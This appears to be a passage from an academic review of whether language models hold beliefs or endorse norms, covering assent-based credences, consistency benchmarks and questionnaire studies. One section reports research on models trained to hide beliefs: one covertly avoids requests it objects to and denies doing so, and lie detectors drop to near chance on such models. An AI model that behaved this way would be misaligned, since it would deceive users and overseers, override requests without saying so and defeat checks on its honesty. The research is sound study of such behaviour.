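| Acted on | ask for the rules of a school canteen | 70 of 100 drafts tell children to clear their plates |

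Someone who only asked the assistant for its view would be wrong about the canteen rules. It is also hard to distinguish a model's stated endorsement of a norm from a prediction of what a speaker would say, because a post-trained model has learned to continue text as one particular speaker, the assistant. If the two differ, the difference is probably whether the process that produces the statement also affects what the model does.

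### Whether models have beliefs

Philosophers have mostly discussed this question for facts, where the equivalent of endorsement is belief. Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *Are Language Models Rational?*, argue that base models generally have no beliefs, even if their internal states represent the world. The argument goes as follows:

1. Each kind of mental state has its own standard of correctness, and the standard for belief is truth. If you imagine that you are the head chef of a French restaurant, nothing is wrong with your imagining just because it is false. If you believe it, your belief is defective.
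2. The standard for a state depends on what the state is supposed to do.
3. Pre-training, the stage that produces a base model, adjusts the model only to match its probabilities to the training text.
4. The internal states of a base model are therefore correct if they help it predict text, whether or not they are true.
5. So none of them are beliefs.

Hofweber and colleagues accept that an accurate picture of the world might help in predicting text about it. But a simpler, false picture would be no worse by this standard if it predicted the text just as well. This is a reply to a possible objection to the fourth step, that such prediction requires an accurate picture.

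Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, reject a similar argument, that a model can't know anything because it only predicts sequences. They point out that a system's goal doesn't determine how the system achieves it. Evolution selected humans for reproductive success, yet humans track the truth in some domains as a by-product. On their view, an internal state is more belief-like the better it meets four standards: accuracy, coherence, uniformity across subjects, and use, meaning that the model relies on the state to produce its output.

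This shows that a base model could have states that work much like beliefs. It doesn't refute the claim that a state's purpose determines whether it is a belief, but that claim matters less to an evaluator, who wants to know what the model will do.

Hofweber and colleagues accept that post-training can change the answer. If human raters reward truthful replies, being true can become part of what the model's states are for. Training on text selected for its truth might have the same effect. They admit that raters can only reward what the raters believe to be true. A further problem with norms is that a rater may reward "You should keep promises" just for being the kind of thing an assistant ought to say.

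### Measuring belief by assent

For models that do have beliefs, Hofweber and colleagues propose a way to measure how strong they are. Philosophers call the strength of a belief a credence, and it runs from 0 to 1. Let as(p) be the total probability of all replies that assent to the question "Is it the case that p?", such as "yes", "sure" and "I couldn't agree more". Let ds(p) be the total for replies that dissent. The credence is then

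cr(p) = as(p) / (as(p) + ds(p))

Counting only "yes" and "no" approximates the full definition and gives the normalised form of the answer-word score. The two results can differ considerably. In the earlier invented example about lying to protect a friend, the approximation gives 0.30 and the full definition gives 0.56, so they put the model on opposite sides of 0.5.

Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, raise several objections to the same formula. The first is that it ignores replies such as "probably" and "unsure". The formula counts "yes" and "no" because they express an attitude to the claim, but "probably" does too, and it isn't clear how to combine a 70 per cent probability of "yes" with a 12 per cent probability of "probably". Hofweber and colleagues exclude such replies so that they can check separately whether a model's stated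 confidence matches its credence. That is reasonable for facts, but "it depends" is often the most accurate answer to a question about a norm, and the formula ignores it.

The second objection is that "Did Fincher direct Fight Club?" and "Is it true that Fincher directed Fight Club?" can get different probabilities of "yes", and nothing in the formula favors one wording. More fundamentally, the model assigns these probabilities to tokens, while credences are about propositions, the things that sentences state. Getting credences from token probabilities requires a principle that connects the two, and Keeling and Street doubt that anyone has a good one.

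Another problem with agreement rates is that they depend on the temperature, a setting that makes sampling more or less predictable. A temperature of T raises every token's probability to the power of 1/T and rescales the results so that they sum to 1. In the example, "yes" has 0.30 of the two answers' combined probability at a temperature of 1, 0.16 at 0.5, and 0.40 at 2. Keeling and Street suggest using a temperature of 1, the usual setting in training, and allowing every token to be sampled. This makes the choice less arbitrary, but they still see no positive reason why the frequency of an answer should match the model's confidence.

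They concluded in 2024 that the claim that models have credences was plausible but unproven. There is now better evidence that models have beliefs, at least in the modest sense that attributing beliefs to them predicts what they do. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) used 500 cases in each of three areas: testing patients for kidney disease, finding the werewolf in a party game, and predicting the results of social science experiments. For each case, nine models answered 16 prompts, three asking how likely something was and 13 asking for a decision. Smolin and Wilder then tested whether a single number per case, treated as the model's degree of belief, could link the answers.

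For the most capable models, a number inferred from their answers about likelihood ranked their decisions correctly in roughly 80 to 95 per cent of comparisons, where guessing would give 50. Predicting the likelihood answers from the decisions worked about as well. The predictions for the strongest models also stayed accurate when the decision took an unfamiliar form, such as a bet instead of a threshold. Weaker models were less predictable, and often needed more confidence to act when the decision was a bet. For the best models, one stated probability had over 90 per cent of the predictive value of all the other answers together.

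These were sampled answers about facts. An equivalent test for norms would infer one number for a model's stance on a norm, such as reporting a colleague's theft, and use that number to predict the model's advice, its edits to a company's code of conduct, and its actions when it finds evidence of theft in a spreadsheet. The closest result so far is less encouraging, since Shen and colleagues found only weak correlations between models' survey answers and their ratings of concrete actions.

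### Credences without truth values

The assent formula is easy to calculate for a norm. It also avoids one problem with "should not", because answering "no" to "Is it the case that you should keep promises?" literally denies the duty to keep promises without prohibiting keeping them. But if norms are neither true nor false, it is hard to say what the result is a credence in.

Hofweber and colleagues argue that credences should be coherent because belief aims at truth, so credences should be close to 1 for true claims and close to 0 for false ones. Their measure of error is the Brier score, the sum of the squared distances from 1 for true claims and from 0 for false ones. Suppose a model has a credence of 0.8 that a shop is open and 0.6 that it is not.

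| Credences (open, not open) | Error if the shop is open | Error if it is not |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 and 0.6 | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| 0.6 and 0.4 | 0.32 | 0.72 |

The second pair adds up to 1 and is more accurate whether or not the shop is open. The philosopher James Joyce proved more generally that for any incoherent set of credences, there is a coherent set that is more accurate whatever the world is like.

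If there are moral facts, the same reasoning applies to "Lying is wrong" and "Lying is not wrong". If norms express attitudes, as expressivists hold, they have no truth value of 1 or 0 to measure the distance from. Coherence would then need another justification. The obvious one is practical, because nobody can act on both approval and disapproval of the same action. Of the four standards from Herrmann and Levinstein, accuracy would no longer apply, but coherence, uniformity and use still would.

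The argument about what states are for can also be adapted to approval. If approval is supposed to guide choices, post-training that rewards a model for acting on a norm could produce something like endorsement. Rewarding the model only for stating the norm might produce only a habit of stating it. Evidence from actions therefore matters more if norms have no truth values.

Incoherent answers are also hard to interpret. Hofweber and colleagues' definition does not require a model's assent to "not p" to match its dissent from p, so a model can have credences even when the two differ. A mismatch could be a failure of rationality, or it could reflect contradictions in the training text. Text about norms surely contains more contradictions than text about capital cities, so a model that agrees with both a norm and its negation may just have learned from text on both sides.

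### Models that hide what they believe

The assent formula measures what Hofweber and colleagues call "revealed belief", and they acknowledge that it doesn't work for models that can lie. Cooney's June 2026 study tested lie detectors on prompted lies and on models trained to hide beliefs. One kind of trained model avoids or reframes requests that could increase animal suffering, such as requests for meat recipes, and denies doing so when asked. An evaluator who relied on the model's answers about itself would miss a value that affects its behaviour.

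Written reasoning alone might not show what the models believed, so Cooney also gave some of them new tasks where the hidden belief was relevant. For example, a model trained to believe that the user was a woman had to translate "I went to the bakery" into French, where the verb ending depends on the speaker's gender. Models trained to believe something about the user's gender acted on it in 60 to 78 per cent of such tasks, depending on the underlying model. They could sometimes have answered well without using the belief, so this is fairly strong evidence that they held it.

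After a possible lie, one of the lie detectors asks the model 50 unrelated yes-or-no questions and calculates an answer-word score for each. A classifier then uses patterns in the 50 scores to distinguish lies from honest answers. The table gives the detectors' median accuracy, with lies and honest answers weighted equally, so guessing gives 0.50.

| Detector | Prompted lies | Trained, hidden beliefs |
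|---|---|---|
| Log-probabilities of answers to unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 |
| Probe trained on honest and deceptive prompts | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| Probe applied when the model answers "Did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 |

Part of the decline comes from a badly placed threshold for calling something a lie. The AUC, which doesn't depend on the threshold, was 0.62 for the log-probability detector and 0.75 for both probes, so their scores still held some information. Training isn't the only cause either, because the log-probability detector and the first probe also did poorly when Cooney used prompts instead of training to make models conceal the user's gender. The "Did you lie?" probe did well on the prompted version, so fine-tuning probably explains its decline.

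These figures show that log-probabilities can detect lies well in easy tests and be useless on models that are hiding something. They don't measure how often a likelihood comparison would fail, because the detector doesn't compare a norm with its negation. Cooney also notes that all such tests are circular. Researchers need some way of detecting a model's belief to know that it believes the opposite of what it says, so they can only study lies that some method can already detect.

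### Consistency under opposed requests

Even without lying, an assistant may avow whatever the question invites. Gupta, O'Shea and Barez (2025), in *VAL-Bench*, tested this with about 115,000 pairs of prompts based on sections of Wikipedia about controversies. One prompt asks the model to explain why "you believe" that sweatshops are a net negative for workers, for example, and the other why "you believe" that they are a necessary and even beneficial part of development. Another model rates the agreement between the two replies from −2 to +2. Two refusals count as +2 and a single refusal as 0. The final score is

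consistency = 25 × (average rating + 2)

It runs from 0 for complete disagreement to 100 for complete agreement.

| Model | Consistency | Replies that were refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 69 | 30% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 68 | 7% |
| Qwen3 235B | 43 | 1% |
| GPT-5 chat | 19 | 0.1% |
| GLM-4.5 Air, base model | 7 | 0.1% |

Refusals account for about 30 of Haiku's 69 points but only 7 of Sonnet's 68, so Claude's high scores don't depend on refusing. But nearly a quarter of Sonnet's replies said it lacked the information to answer, and two such replies can easily agree. Reasoning before answering made no difference to Sonnet's score, although the reasoning version of Qwen3 235B scored 57.

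A model with a low score may still have a stance. GPT-5 chat may have treated the prompts as requests for essays, and a student who writes essays for both sides of a debate may have firm views. A high score doesn't prove that a model endorses a norm. Gupta and colleagues point out that a model can score well while prioritising values that many people consider undesirable. A model could also score well by repeating a policy it learned in post-training, whether or not that policy affects its other behaviour.

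### Questionnaires and realistic replies

*Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* (Song, Choi and colleagues, 2025) compared how eight open-weight models describe themselves in questionnaires with what they are likely to write. The models answered two standard questionnaires about values, such as benevolence and power, and two about personality. To measure what the models were likely to write, the researchers used 104 real requests for advice or conversation, each with five possible replies. Ratings from 681 people had shown which values and traits each reply expressed. A model's score for a value was the average log-probability it gave to the replies that expressed that value.

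The two questionnaires gave similar rankings of a model's values, with an average correlation of 0.74. Rankings based on the replies had correlations of only 0.31 and 0.28 with the questionnaire rankings. A model that rated itself as benevolent on one item usually did so on the others, but it didn't consistently assign higher probabilities to benevolent replies.

Song and colleagues suggest that models recognise what a questionnaire item measures. The models could identify the value or trait behind most questionnaire items but hardly ever the one behind a realistic reply. Rewriting the items to be less obvious made answers about the same personality trait much less consistent. The effect on answers about values was weaker and not statistically significant. When models were told to answer as, for example, an older or a right-wing person, their questionnaire answers changed roughly in line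 with how real people in those groups differ. The probabilities of their replies didn't follow this pattern. Questionnaire answers may therefore mostly reflect what models have learned about people's values.

The measure of behaviour is also based on likelihoods, which partly reflect a reply's length and wording. The gap remained when Song and colleagues repeated the analysis with averages per token, but averaging doesn't remove the effect of wording. Such noise would lower the correlations even if a model had stable values. People's questionnaire answers did predict which replies they identified with, so the replies have some relation to values. But people rated the replies, whereas the models' scores came from probabilities. The study is good evidence that questionnaires and reply likelihoods can't replace each other, and weaker evidence about which is closer to what a model would freely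 write.

### Assertion and belief

Treating an avowal as evidence of endorsement assumes that the speaker believes what they assert. The philosopher G. E. Moore noticed that "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is" sounds absurd, although both halves could be true. The usual explanation is that asserting something presents the speaker as believing it, which the second half denies. In October 2026, Zheng, Cao and colleagues tested whether models understand this connection (*Assertion and Belief*, 2026).

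The 12 models, including Claude Haiku 5.5, generally judged such sentences less sensible than ordinary ones but more sensible than contradictions, as people do. They accepted the sentences far more often if the speaker, Robin, was reading the first half aloud from a worksheet. When the models used reasoning, acceptance rose by 53 percentage points, compared with 6 for ordinary sentences. The models were therefore responding to whether Robin was asserting something, not just to the words.

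Zheng and colleagues then asked what Robin would say in various situations. In one, Robin has good evidence that a glass skywalk is safe but doesn't believe it. Nearly all the models answered that she might say it isn't safe, which implies that speakers assert what they believe, even against the evidence. But when asked which situations could explain her saying "The skywalk is safe, but I don't believe it is", many models chose some in which, by their earlier answers, she wouldn't say it. The models' written reasoning often applied a learned rule about the paradox, and some of it mentioned Moore by name.

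Models know that assertion normally expresses belief, but they may know it only as a fact about sentences. The study used sampled judgements and ratings about a fictional speaker, so it doesn't show whether the models' own assertions express beliefs. A similar test for norms could use the sentence "Lying is wrong, but I have nothing against it". A model could reject this sentence by applying a rule, even if it has nothing against lying.

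### Which observations would support endorsement

A press officer can defend an employer's policy in any wording, reject its negation and never contradict a colleague, all without agreeing with the policy. Many tests of models check only for this kind of consistency. The table below separates those tests from ones that would give some evidence that a model endorses a norm.

| Observation | What it supports |
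|---|---|
| The verdict stays the same after rewording and under opposed requests | consistency |
| Credences in "wrong" and "not wrong" add up to 1 | consistency |
| The avowal predicts choices in tasks that don't mention the norm | endorsement, weakly |
| The model follows the norm when the user would prefer otherwise | endorsement, more strongly |
| Changing one internal state changes both the avowal and the choices | endorsement, more strongly |

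Choices that match a stated norm are weak evidence that a model endorses it, because developers could train the model to state the norm and to follow it separately. The statements and the behavior would then match without having anything in common inside the model. Researchers can test for this by intervening on the model's internal states. Experiments with moral probes have changed models' answers this way, but to support endorsement, the same intervention would also have to change what the model does in other tasks.

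It is also unclear whether an endorsement would belong to the model or to a single conversation. Smolin and Wilder had two models reason about the same case several times, then asked for a probability repeatedly after each line of reasoning. About half of the variation in the answers to a case came from differences between lines of reasoning. If norms behave similarly, the same model could reach different stances on a norm in two conversations and act on each stance in the conversation that produced it. A sentence score taken before any conversation would give a single number for both.
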